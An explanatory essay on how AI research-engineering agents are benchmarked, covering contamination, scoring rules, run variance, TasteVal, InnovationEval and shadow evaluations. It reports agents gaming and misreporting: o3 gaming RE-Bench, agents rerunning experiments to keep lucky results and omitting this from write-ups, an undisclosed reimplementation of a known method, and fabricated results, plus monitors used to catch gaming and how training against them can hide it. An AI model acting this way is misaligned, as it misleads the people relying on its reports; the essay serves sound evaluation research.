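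Benchmarks built on recent papers become contaminated just as quickly. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that newer models came out before the researchers had finished writing up their results from Epoch AI's InnovationEval, and that these models had probably seen the paper behind it. Kirgis and colleagues avoid this in their shadow evaluations by using unpublished papers. But once a paper is published, they need a new one to test later models, and a difference between two models' results may then reflect a difference between the papers.

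Keeping the tasks private keeps them useful for longer, provided that nobody leaks them, but it can also hide their faults. Anyone can download MLE-bench's data, notice a revealing field and report it, but users of a private benchmark have to trust its owners to find such errors. Epoch AI now reviews the quality of benchmarks and often lacks the information it needs. Of the eight benchmarks in a batch that *The Epoch Brief* announced in October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), one passed, three were flawed and four did not provide enough information for a verdict. A designer can reduce this problem by publishing some example tasks and giving independent auditors access to the rest.

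Live competitions let outsiders check a result without seeing the answers in advance. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* recommends them for their protection against leakage and contamination. The agent *CoMind* (2025) competed in eight Kaggle competitions that were still open, so its ranks came from Kaggle itself. However, entrants often share code during a contest, and an agent that can read it may borrow much of its solution. Some human competitors now use coding agents too, as Lukyanenko did, so a rank won against them in 2026 means something different from the same rank in 2018.

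Newly written tasks like those in RE-Bench start with no published solutions, but o3 still gamed them. Designers can make gaming harder by running the final grader on a separate machine and using test data the agent never sees, but they still need to examine how the agent got its score. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) automates part of this by recording which files the agent opens and comparing the agent's reported score with one from a trusted program.

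Other designers have language models read the logs. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that a model was highly effective at detecting clear cases of gaming in programming problems, and that hidden tests added little. Hidden tests were more informative in BaitBench, probably because the code for an illegitimate prediction can look like ordinary data analysis.

Automatic reviewers also raise false alarms. MLE-bench's log-reading tool suspected that 14.1 percent of o1-preview's medal-winning submissions contained predictions written by hand, but human reviewers cleared all of them. Missed cases are harder to count. METR compared two methods on a set of RE-Bench runs by an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A search for unusually high scores found three genuine cases of gaming and a language-model monitor found four, but only two cases were found by both. If the methods were independent, the estimated total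 would be 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, one more than the five METR knew about. The numbers are too small for a reliable estimate, but either method alone would have missed some cases.

Outside reviewers may not be able to see all the evidence they need to detect gaming. OpenAI does not normally release o3's private reasoning, so METR gave the company a program to search it for signs of gaming. OpenAI ran the program on 2,752 of METR's past queries and sent back 25 examples, including the 15 most suspicious, and METR confirmed that the program had identified real cases. METR also warns against training models to avoid behavior that a monitor detects, because they may learn to game tasks in ways the monitor misses. If a developer has trained a model this way, a log with no detected gaming is weaker evidence that the model's score is genuine.

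## How should results on very different tasks be scored and combined?

A benchmark's results come in different units, so a plain average of them is meaningless. MLGym reports accuracy for classifying photographs, seconds for the 3-SAT solver and points for Breakout, and on some tasks a lower score is better. In MLGym's 2025 results, GPT-4o scored 0.733 on CIFAR-10 and −215.776 on the task of driving a car up a hill, so its average would depend almost entirely on the car task.

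Suppose two invented agents attempt three tasks. Each task has a starting solution and a strong reference solution.

| Task | Start | Reference | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's error rate (lower is better) | 20% | 10% | 10% | 14% |
| Game score (higher is better) | 100 | 200 | 200 | 160 |
| Running time (lower is better) | 16 s | 8 s | 12 s | 2 s |

Which of two agents is better can depend on the scoring rule. For example, agent A matches the reference on two tasks and gets halfway to it on the third. Agent B falls short on two tasks, but on the other its program runs four times as fast as the reference.

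### Passes and ratios

The simplest rule counts successes:

share passed = tasks passed / tasks attempted

MLE-bench's medal rate works this way. Turning every result into a pass or fail removes the units, but it also discards most of the information. If passing means matching the reference, B's time of 2 seconds counts the same as 8 seconds would, and A's 12 seconds counts the same as no improvement.

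ResearchGym keeps more of the information by dividing:

normalised performance = agent's score / published best score

On its task of learning new image classes, this gives the agent's best run a ratio of 80.42 / 88.01, or 0.91. The starting code, which did better than the agent, gets 0.99. Garikaparthi and colleagues warn that many of their results with ratios above 0.9 are worse than the baseline.

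Ratios also depend on how a metric is expressed. Cutting an error rate from 20 to 10 percent is a 50 percent improvement, but the same result expressed as accuracy, from 80 to 90 percent, is a 12.5 percent improvement. This affects any average of percentage gains, such as the one *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports for agents tested on 20 scientific benchmarks. The paper's largest gain, 64.4 percent, was a reduction in a loss, whereas an accuracy that starts at 80 percent can rise by at most 25 percent.

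### Position between two reference points

RE-Bench, like MLRC-Bench, measures how much of the distance from the starting solution to the reference the agent has covered:

position = (agent − start) / (reference − start)

The formula works whether higher or lower is better, and it exposes the weak result on image classes, which becomes (80.42 − 86.75) / (88.01 − 86.75), or about −5. But this score is too harsh. The agent lost six points of accuracy, and the score is so low only because the paper's own gain was small. In an average over five tasks, it would outweigh perfect matches on the other four.

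*AgentHPOBench* (2026), which tests how well agents tune settings, therefore limits each task's score to between −1 and 1. The upper limit also removes any credit for beating the reference. MLS-Bench uses a curve that flattens instead. For a metric with no natural maximum, the formula that Lyu and colleagues give is equivalent to

score = 100 × (2 / (1 + 3⁻ᵈ) − 1)

where d is the agent's distance above the worst human baseline, divided by the best baseline's distance. Matching the best baseline (d = 1) earns 50 points, going twice as far earns 80, and going three times as far earns 93. An agent always gains by improving, but one spectacular result can't dominate the average.

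### Performance profiles

MLGym compares each method with the best method in the same test, so it needs no reference solution. If lower scores are better, the performance ratio r is the method's score divided by the best score. If higher scores are better, r is the best score divided by the method's score. The best method on a task always has r = 1, and the others have larger values.

A method's performance profile is a curve:

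ρ(τ) = share of tasks on which log₁₀ r ≤ τ

At τ = 0, a method's curve gives the share of tasks on which the method was the best. At τ = 0.3, it gives the share on which the method came within a factor of about two of the best. The final score, AUP, is the area under this curve up to the point where every method's curve has reached 1. Nathani and colleagues write the integral as starting from τ = 1, but the best method is at 0 on a logarithmic scale, so the calculation below for two invented agents starts at 0.

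One scoring rule treats any method that fails or doesn't beat the baseline as 5 percent worse than the baseline. GPT-4o's very poor result on the driving task therefore lowers its score no more than a failed run would.

The drawback is that a method's score depends on its competitors. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 1.150 when the researchers used each model's best attempt and 1.176 when they used its best final submission, although a model's best attempt can't be worse than its submission. The troop-placement game Colonel Blotto partly explains this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best attempt there earned 0.576, more than twice o1-preview's 0.248, but the strategy it submitted earned only 0.228, so o1-preview did better by comparison.

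Blotto also shows why ratios need a meaningful zero. The baseline's reward was −0.248, so its ratio to the best score is negative and has no logarithm. Claude's score was 13 times that of Llama 3.1 (0.043), but adding 1 to every payoff would shrink that ratio to 1.5 without otherwise changing the game.

### AIRS-Bench and the last few percent

AIRS-Bench measures position between two points, but first transforms the scores:

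normalised score = (φ(agent) − φ(worst)) / (φ(published best) − φ(worst))

φ(s) = −log₁₀ |s − best possible score|

With the transformation, each tenfold reduction in error earns the same credit, so going from 99 to 99.9 percent accuracy earns as much as going from 90 to 99. Suppose the worst run reached 50 percent accuracy, the best published method reached 95 and the agent reached 90. The agent would score 0.89 without the transformation but 0.70 with it, because the agent still makes twice as many errors as the published method.

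"Worst" means the worst score by any tested agent. If somebody added an agent that scored 10 percent, the 0.70 would rise to 0.76, even though the agent that earned it had done nothing different. The *TML-bench* rule, as Pinchuk describes it, depends even more on which other models are tested, since the best gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Updating the reference points causes the same problem. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes moving the upper reference as stronger models appeared, and states that combined scores are directly comparable only when they use the same references.

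### The two agents change places

AIRS-Bench's formula can't score the invented game, which has no best possible score. The other rules give these averages for the two agents:

| Rule | Agent A | Agent B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that match the reference | 0.67 | 0.33 | A |
| Position, capped at the reference | 0.83 | 0.73 | A |
| Position, uncapped | 0.83 | 0.98 | B |
| Ratio to the reference (inverted if lower is better) | 0.89 | 1.84 | B |
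| Area under the performance profile | 0.52 | 0.70 | B |

B's lead comes entirely from the running-time task, and without that task A would win under every rule. A company that needs every component to meet a standard should prefer A, while someone looking for signs that agents can beat human methods would be more interested in B.

Another option is to count the tasks on which each agent did better, ignoring the size of the difference. A then wins by two to one. Lupidi and colleagues report a rating of this type alongside their normalised score, using the Elo system from chess and treating the published results as one more player. However, this method counts beating a rival by a millisecond as much as beating it sixfold.

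Voting systems also have to combine rankings. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more candidates, no method of combining rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) reviews attempts to apply this theorem to benchmarks, including a 2024 analysis that found a trade-off between diversity and stability. The more tasks differ in which model performs best, the more easily a small change, such as adding another model, can reorder the combined ranking.

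### Rescoring eight benchmarks

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when it stops separating the best systems, and they usually respond by making a harder version. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) argue in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* that much saturation comes from the scoring. Using published runs from eight benchmarks, they sorted each benchmark's top agents into tiers, starting a new tier only when an agent was significantly worse than the leader of the tier above.

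On ALE-Bench, the set of 40 optimisation contests, the official scores split the top ten models into three tiers. When the researchers marked each run as passing if it beat the median human contestant, five models passed 39 of the 40 problems and all ten fell into one tier. Nearly half of all runs beat the median contestant, but pass/fail scoring didn't measure by how much. Partial credit for runs below the median didn't restore the three tiers, but extra credit for runs above it did.

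The table gives the number of tiers among the top ten models for the five benchmarks with suitable data. SWE-fficiency, a benchmark on speeding up real software, has only seven models.

| Benchmark | Runs above the reference | Official score | Pass/fail | Capped at the reference | Credit above the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 47.8% | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune | 70.6% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
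| SWE-fficiency | 36.3% | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| METR's tasks | 3.7% | Pass/fail | 3 | 3 | Not available |
| MLE-bench | 10.8% | Pass/fail | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Extra credit for beating the reference helps mainly when many runs already beat it and pass/fail marks no longer separate the leaders. On MLE-bench, medals separated the top agents slightly better than finer scores did, because a few extreme Kaggle results added noise to the finer scores. SWE-fficiency's official score is continuous but could not separate any of the seven models. It uses a harmonic mean, which lets failed tasks dominate the score.

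Raising the pass mark helps distinguish the newest models but makes many older ones indistinguishable. When the pass mark on ALE-Bench was the contest winner's score, the newest models formed two tiers, but 89 percent of the models released by the end of 2025 scored zero on every task.

Dong and colleagues recommend a clipped log-ratio:

score = log(agent / start) / log(reference / start), limited to between 0 and 3

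A submission that fails the validity check gets 0. The score uses a logarithm because it must meet two requirements. It must not depend on the unit, so it can use only the ratio of the result to the starting point. Successive improvements must also add up, so that doubling a program's speed and then tripling it earns the sum of the two separate gains. The only continuous functions with f(xy) = f(x) + f(y) are multiples of the logarithm. Agent B halved the running time three times while the reference halved it once, so B scores 3 on that task. Across all three tasks, A scores 0.81 and B scores 1.40.

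The limit of 3 is a convention that stops one task from dominating. In SWE-fficiency, one expert had made a program only 0.1 percent faster, and without a limit that task would have made up a third of the total score. For measures without a natural zero, including Kaggle metrics, Dong and colleagues use the ordinary position formula with the same limits. They also date and freeze the starting and reference scores so that later results stay on the same scale.

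The evidence for this score comes mostly from ALE-Bench, where the researchers had to estimate the release dates of many models. AlgoTune provides only weak support. On MLE-bench, the closest of the five benchmarks to machine-learning research, the new score was no improvement.

A better formula for combining scores also cannot correct a grader's errors. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug-fixing tasks, neighbouring agents in the top ten are typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart, while stricter tests reject 17.7 percent of the typical agent's accepted solutions. Correcting the verdicts reversed the order of 8 of 18 neighbouring pairs. Deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many, so the order of neighbouring agents on that leaderboard is noise.

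### Do finer scores reveal ability or only tuning?

Pass/fail marks can hide large differences. Dong and colleagues reran 13 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line problems, whose tests measure a quantity but record only a pass or fail. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on passes. All their runs passed on a task about optimising an investment portfolio, but the median speed-up was 10.9 times with Opus 5 and 1.3 times with the other two.

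A finer score also rewards routine tuning. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) added tuning advice to the AIDE scaffold without changing the model, and AIDE's scores rose in seven of nine competitions, by 0.388 in one of them. Similar advice sometimes hurt another scaffold, ML-Master, by steering it towards code that crashed.

Zhong and colleagues looked at where the gains came from, which the scores alone could not show. Four agents had 12 hours and eight GPUs to improve the best published model on each scientific benchmark. At least one agent succeeded on every benchmark, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average gain, 10.4 percent. Almost all the gains came from familiar engineering. For example, switching to a better-suited object detector raised a score for finding cones on Mars from 16.5 to 30.4. When the researchers added instructions for generating ideas and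 managing experiments, Opus's average gain rose to 20.1 percent and its changes became more varied and more specific to each science.

Tuning is part of research engineering, so a benchmark of engineering skill should reward it. For claims about new methods, the designer can tune the baseline with the same budget and count only the agent's improvement over the tuned baseline. If tuning raises a baseline from 80 to 84 percent and the agent's new method reaches 85, the method has contributed one percentage point.

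### Repeated runs, best runs and failed runs

The same agent can get different results on the same task. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each agent's best and worst overall scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores still varied when the models were set to always choose the most probable next word. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a true gain of two points takes about nine runs, and a gain of one point about 36, as reported in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026).

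Small leads from single runs often disappear when the runs are repeated. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports a comparison in which the initial lead was 0.054, partly because of a 0.300 advantage on one task. Repeated runs reduced the lead to 0.0035, too small to distinguish from zero. Some agents are more consistent. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra got the same score in all five runs on 48 of 50 computer-use tasks. Designers therefore need to measure the variation for each agent and set of tasks.

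With several runs, a designer must also decide what to report. If an agent solves a task in c of m runs, two common measures for a random selection of k runs are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The first is the chance that at least one run succeeds, the second that all of them do. One agent in the experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4 percent of tasks in a typical attempt, 52.9 percent at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5 percent in all five.

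ResearchGym's GPT-5 agent scores a normalised 0.39 on average and 0.76 when only the best of three runs counts. On the image-class task, its accuracy averaged 30.75 percent, but its best run reached 80.42 percent. The average is more relevant to someone who will run the agent only once. A best score also tends to rise with the number of attempts, so MLGym's best of four is not comparable with MLRC-Bench's best of eight.

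A scoring method must also specify how to count failed runs. Lupidi and colleagues count them as zero, while Pinchuk takes the median of the first five successful runs. An agent that fails half the time and otherwise scores 0.8 would get 0.4 by the first method and 0.8 by the second.

### Why five to seven tasks support only weak general claims

As with RE-Bench's seven environments, repeating the same tasks says little about how an agent would do on others. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), which has 100 coding tasks, reports the two kinds of uncertainty separately, with one interval for variation between runs and another for the choice of tasks. With n tasks and k runs of each, the standard error of the average is

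√(variance between tasks / n + variance between runs / (n × k))

Suppose both variances are 0.09, a standard deviation of 0.3. Running five tasks once each gives a standard error of 0.19. Running each of them ten times reduces it to 0.14, and more runs cannot bring it below 0.13. Running 75 tasks once each gives 0.05.

ResearchGym's five task averages range from 0.14 to 0.64. If the tasks were a random sample of recent research problems, a 95 percent confidence interval for the agent's average on all such problems would run from about 0.10 to 0.69. But the researchers chose the five by hand for feasibility and variety, so even that interval may be too optimistic.

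Comparing two agents on the same tasks removes some of the noise, because both face the same difficulties. Even so, wins alone show a difference only when one agent's record is nearly perfect. If two agents were equally good, one of them would win all five tasks by chance about 6 percent of the time, which is above the usual 5 percent threshold. With seven tasks, winning all seven meets the threshold, but winning six does not, because chance would produce a record at least that lopsided 12.5 percent of the time.

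A small benchmark can support other claims. One properly checked run that beats a published method proves that an agent can do so, but it doesn't show how often the agent would succeed on the next paper.

### Why the budget and scaffold belong with the score

Which of two competitors scores higher can depend on how long they work. In RE-Bench, METR found that agents outscored human experts when both had two hours but scored lower when both had eight or more, so the claim that "agents beat experts" is incomplete without a time limit.

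The choice of scaffold can change the ranking in the same way. Bjarnason and colleagues ran the open models Devstral-2 and DeepSWE-preview in two scaffolds. Devstral-2 led by 63.5 to 31.4 percent in their own minimal scaffold, but the two models scored 34.9 and 34.4 percent in R2E-Gym, the scaffold used to train DeepSWE-preview. A table that listed only the models could show either a large lead or a near tie, depending on which scaffold was used.

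Agents with the same score can differ in cost. Dong and colleagues found a sevenfold difference in median tokens per run among six agents tied at the top of Terminal-Bench. They advise reporting cost alongside quality and never combining the two into one number. On ALE-Bench, varying the weight given to cost between 0.5 and 2 reversed the order of 129 of 137 neighbouring pairs, so a combined ranking would depend largely on the choice of weight.

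Developers often change these conditions from one model to the next. Dong and colleagues examined 57 reports that seven AI companies published with their leading models between 2024 and 2026. Only about a third of the agent results came from the same benchmark, version, subset of tasks and scaffold that the company had used for its previous leading model.

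## Can a benchmark test the choice of experiments and the judgement of results?

Most research-engineering scores mix skill in choosing experiments with skill in carrying them out. In MLRC-Bench and ResearchGym, agents often failed even when researchers gave them a good idea, so their scores are poor evidence of how well the agents choose experiments.

Research taste is skill in choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* (December 2025) divides it into strategic taste, "picking what mountain to climb on", and tactical taste, "choosing how to climb the mountain". Taste becomes more valuable as agents take over the coding, because computing power then limits how many experiments a company can run.

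### TasteVal: one agent chooses, another writes the code

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark released in October, measures tactical taste by splitting the work between two agents. The Researcher, which is the model being tested, reads the task, describes an experiment in ordinary language, reads the Coder's report and decides what to try next. The Coder writes the code, runs it on one H100 GPU and reports the numbers without interpreting them. Claude Opus 4.8 is the Coder in every run, so a difference between two models' scores should come from their choice of experiments.

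Two language-model monitors keep the roles separate. One rejects any experiment description that contains code or leaves research decisions to the Coder. The other rejects reports that reveal test scores or suggest a next step.

The eight tasks are private, but Jaffe and Sherburn published the instructions for another task that they wrote but did not use. The Researcher must choose 500 million tokens of training text from about five billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages. The Coder trains a small language model on the selection, and the score is the model's average loss, with every language counting equally. The pool contains about 1.2 billion tokens of German but only 12 million of Zulu. Giving each language an equal share of 55.5 million tokens would mean repeating the Zulu pages four or five times in training. The Researcher has to decide whether that much repetition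 is worthwhile, how strictly to filter out menus and spam, and which of these questions to spend GPU time on first.

Each run has 40 hours of GPU time within an overall limit of 120 hours. The Researcher runs one experiment at a time and sees validation scores, but not the test score that decides the result.

Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each expert spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field, then directed the same Coder under the same limits, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became its expert baseline.

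Splitting the work between a Researcher and a Coder might have handicapped the models, since the Researcher never sees the code. To check, the team had Opus 4.8 do both jobs as a single agent. It scored 0.80 on the benchmark's main measure, compared with 0.84 when it directed a separate Coder. The difference is well within the margin of error.

### The compute multiplier

That main measure expresses taste as a saving in GPU time:

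compute multiplier = expert's GPU-hours to reach a score / model's GPU-hours to reach the same score

Two runs rarely finish with the same score, so the comparison uses the lower final score. Suppose a naive solution scores 0 and the expert uses the full 40-hour budget to finish with 1. If a model passes 1 after 20 hours and finishes with 1.5, its compute multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If a weaker model finishes its 40 hours with a score that the expert passed after four, its multiplier is 4/40 = 0.1.

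A multiplier of 2 means getting the same result in half the time on the same hardware. This differs from getting the same result with half as many GPUs, because a researcher who runs experiments one after another can learn from each before choosing the next.

TasteVal also has a performance multiplier, which compares final scores regardless of time. The stronger model in the example would get 1.5. The table gives both measures for selected models.

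| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.14 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.21 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16 to 0.54 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 0.31 to 1.09 | 0.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 | 1.01 |
| Best expert on each task | 1 | | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77 to 3.02 | 1.13 |
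| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75 to 3.70 | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 | 1.14 |

Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.30 is equivalent to reaching the best expert's final score in about 17 hours instead of 40. The interval is wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can differ between them by orders of magnitude. Opus 5.5 refused one task, but rescoring everyone on the other seven lowered its multiplier only to 2.25.

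The comparison favours the human experts, since a model's figure is the average of six runs per task and the human figure is the best of at least two attempts. The models were also much cheaper. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, including GPU time, while an expert's run cost $9,123.

### Why the two measures show different trends

Until December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14.0 months. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months, with a 95 percent interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. The performance multiplier from the same runs has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no statistically significant change of pace.

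Diminishing returns probably explain the difference. A few obvious improvements raise the score quickly at the start of a run, and later gains take many more experiments. Near the expert's final score, a small improvement therefore corresponds to many GPU-hours. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the performance multiplier rose by a factor of 2.4 and the compute multiplier by a factor of 4. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, the performance multiplier rose by a factor of only 1.6, but the compute multiplier rose by a factor of 8.

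A rough calculation shows how sharply returns would have to diminish. Suppose an expert's score is proportional to (GPU-hours)ᵃ. The doubling time of the compute multiplier is then a times that of the performance multiplier. The recent figures of 3.0 and 14.6 months give a = 0.21, so doubling an expert's GPU time raises the score by about 15 percent. The earlier figures give a = 0.96, so doubling the time almost doubles the score. A learning curve that is steep at first and nearly flat by the fortieth hour would fit both values of a.

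Steady progress in final scores can therefore look like a sudden acceleration in hours saved. The saving is real for a company that pays for GPUs, but it doesn't show that the quality of the models' results is improving faster than before. The performance trend is also uncertain, with an interval of 8.4 to 29.8 months, so a modest acceleration could have gone undetected.

Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of measure. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into the AI Futures Model, a simulation of future AI development, the probability that improvements in taste alone would make progress self-reinforcing rose from 51 to 88 percent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the trend will continue, that it applies to research on far more than one GPU, and that models are getting better at choosing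 problems as quickly as at choosing experiments.

### Research taste or metric optimisation?

TasteVal gives the Researcher a question, a dataset and a quick, reliable validation score. A critic could reasonably say that it measures skill at raising that score, which is only part of taste.

The submissions support this objection. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model with web access compare 540 of the models' final submissions with published work and classify each as a tuned version of a known recipe, a combination of known components, a modification of a component, or an invention. It found no inventions among these submissions or in about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. It also found none among the experts' submissions, of which 20 percent were tuned recipes, 72 percent were combinations and 8 percent included a modified component. Forty hours on one GPU may not give models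 or experts much reason to invent, so the absence of inventions is better evidence about the tasks than about the models.

The team also made "messy" versions of four tasks by withholding the metric, the validation data and the validation scores. Claude Opus 5's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant, and the experts' scores came from the ordinary versions. Even so, drops of more than half suggest that much of a model's apparent taste depends on having a clean score to follow. Both models built their own test sets. Opus 5 often looked for public data that resembled what it expected the hidden test to contain, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and scores on that data often predicted the test score poorly.

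The models were also worse than the best experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. In the strongest human runs, the experts first measured how much the score varied when they repeated an experiment, and later ignored any gain smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment, whereas the experts usually changed one thing at a time. It still achieved a compute multiplier of 1.72. Mistaking a lucky gain for a real one wastes some GPU time when the final score comes from a hidden test and each experiment uses fairly little compute, but in a published paper it would produce a false finding.

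Another experiment tested judgement more directly by having models predict the validation scores of 1,173 experiments from TasteVal runs, given a description of each experiment and the results before it. A model that can predict a result doesn't need to spend GPU time obtaining it. Jaffe and Sherburn divided each error by the typical change between scores earlier in the run. Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.61, and random variation in training would leave even a perfect forecaster with an error of about 0.21. Models have closed roughly half of that gap, and their error has fallen by only about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo, which is much slower than the progress measured by the compute multiplier.

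### InnovationEval: finding a method as good as a published one

Epoch AI's InnovationEval requires an agent to devise a new way of training a language model after its initial training, not just recombine known methods. Owen and Bye compare the result with a recent paper that the agent has not seen, which introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had a strong existing method as a baseline and 3,000 GPU-hours, 75 times the GPU time of a TasteVal run. Neither had internet access.

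Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Fable 5 found anything comparable to SDPO. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's improvement over the baseline. But it made training much slower, so it should be compared with what the alternatives achieve in the same time. After that adjustment, and counting only the part of the method within the task's scope, the figure was 15 percent. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier techniques. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

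Both agents wrote as though they had succeeded, so a researcher who delegated this project would have had to check everything. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest results. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the scores. In its transcript, Fable 5 acknowledged that the only purpose of the repeats was to get a better saved copy of the model by luck. Its final account gave them no more than a brief mention, and GPT-5.6 Sol left its own repeats out entirely. Both write-ups also described at length mechanisms that had contributed little, and barely acknowledged the existing work those mechanisms drew on.

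Owen and Bye also tested newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper and so already knew the answer. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly reimplementing SDPO. It searched the starting code for the method's name but didn't mention SDPO in its account of the work. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several experiments gave negative results. Fable 5 also fell short of the published score when the researchers gave it the paper's text.

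Agents therefore struggled not only to find the idea but also to make a known idea work and to persist with it through early failures. However, the 15 percent figure describes only one problem and one unusually successful answer to it. Good researchers who had never read the SDPO paper might also fail to match that answer with 3,000 GPU-hours.

### Shadow evaluations: two unpublished research questions

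The shadow evaluations that Kirgis and colleagues reported at the end of July 2026 had no target score. An agent worked on the research question from an unpublished paper, and some of the paper's authors, who had already spent months on the question, reviewed the result as they would a conference submission.

The researchers used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One concerned the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other required a detector for cases where a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given new data that no longer resembles what it learned from. The people who would later act as reviewers wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches.

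The agent used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. For each question it had six days, $3,000 for model fees, additional GPU credits and full web access. It completed all the engineering without human help. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese republication of a *Nature* news report, adds that the agent ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck on errors and noticed some of its own fabrications.

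The reviewers rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1 out of 6. The personas paper's best mark was 3 out of 4 for originality, because the agent had built new datasets and some new methods. It got 2 for quality and 1 for clarity. The reviewers objected that the choices of data and experiments were unprincipled, that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence, and that the writing was hard to understand.

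More than a hundred hours of reading the logs revealed five recurring failures. The most basic was poor judgement of what makes a result publishable. The agents proposed research directions much like the human authors' own, dismissed them after testing them on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets, and then presented these weak negative results as substantial findings.

The agents also responded unimaginatively to criticism, mostly adding caveats and carrying on. Their instructions required them to get reviews from other AI systems. Over dozens of rounds, these systems never recommended acceptance, and they identified many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised.

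The agents also did not back out of dead ends. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours of a six-day project and never fundamentally changed direction. They managed their resources badly, finishing hours early with more than half of the model budget unspent, even though neither paper met the agents' own standard. They drifted from explicit instructions about how long to explore, how often to seek reviews and how long the paper could be, and both papers would have failed a conference's formatting rules.

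### How much can two rejected papers show?

Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents would fail. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred the approaches they had taken themselves. Three of the people who helped with the questions and reviews also coauthored the evaluation, so they were not independent of it. The evidence would be better if reviewers read an agent's paper and a person's paper on the same question without being told which was which.

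The agents had six days, while the papers' authors had worked for months. The shadow evaluations therefore test whether an agent can meet a conference's standard, not whether it does better than a person in the same time.

The scaffold might also explain the failures. An outside expert quoted by Huxiu thought stricter controls in the scaffold would solve some of the problems, which seems plausible for unspent budgets and ignored page limits. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw nearly all of the same failures, which makes a fault peculiar to OpenClaw less likely. A scaffold designed for long research projects might still do better.

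In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the researchers note that they are known for a particular position in the debate on self-improving AI, and that this could influence the work. They recruited collaborators with other views and reported where they differed. For example, some thought the agents lacked creativity, while others thought the agents had committed themselves too early and could no longer use feedback. The team also released the reviews and most of the logs so that other experts can judge for themselves.

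### Reviewers who read only the paper

Some developers have used ordinary peer review to judge AI-written research. Sakana AI sent three papers by its AI Scientist to an ICLR 2025 workshop. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the company withdrew it as agreed. Intology reported that its system Zochi had a paper accepted at the main ACL conference, though people helped prepare the manuscript.

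An acceptance is hard to interpret without knowing how many papers the developer submitted. If each had a 10 percent chance, twenty submissions would produce two acceptances on average. Reviewing is also noisy, as the NeurIPS experiments with two committees showed. Reviewers seldom have time to check the code, so an invented result can pass if the paper is well written.

A language model can review far more papers than people can. *MLR-Bench* (2025) has agents develop 201 research topics, drawn from workshops at three major conferences, from an idea to a finished paper. Its grader, MLR-Judge, combines language-model reviewers with detailed marking schemes. The designers report high agreement between this judge and expert reviewers. They found that coding agents frequently produced fabricated or invalid experimental results, in about 80 percent of cases in one test.

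Agreement with human reviewers shows that a model can review work about as they would, but not that either the model or the reviewers can tell whether the experiments took place.

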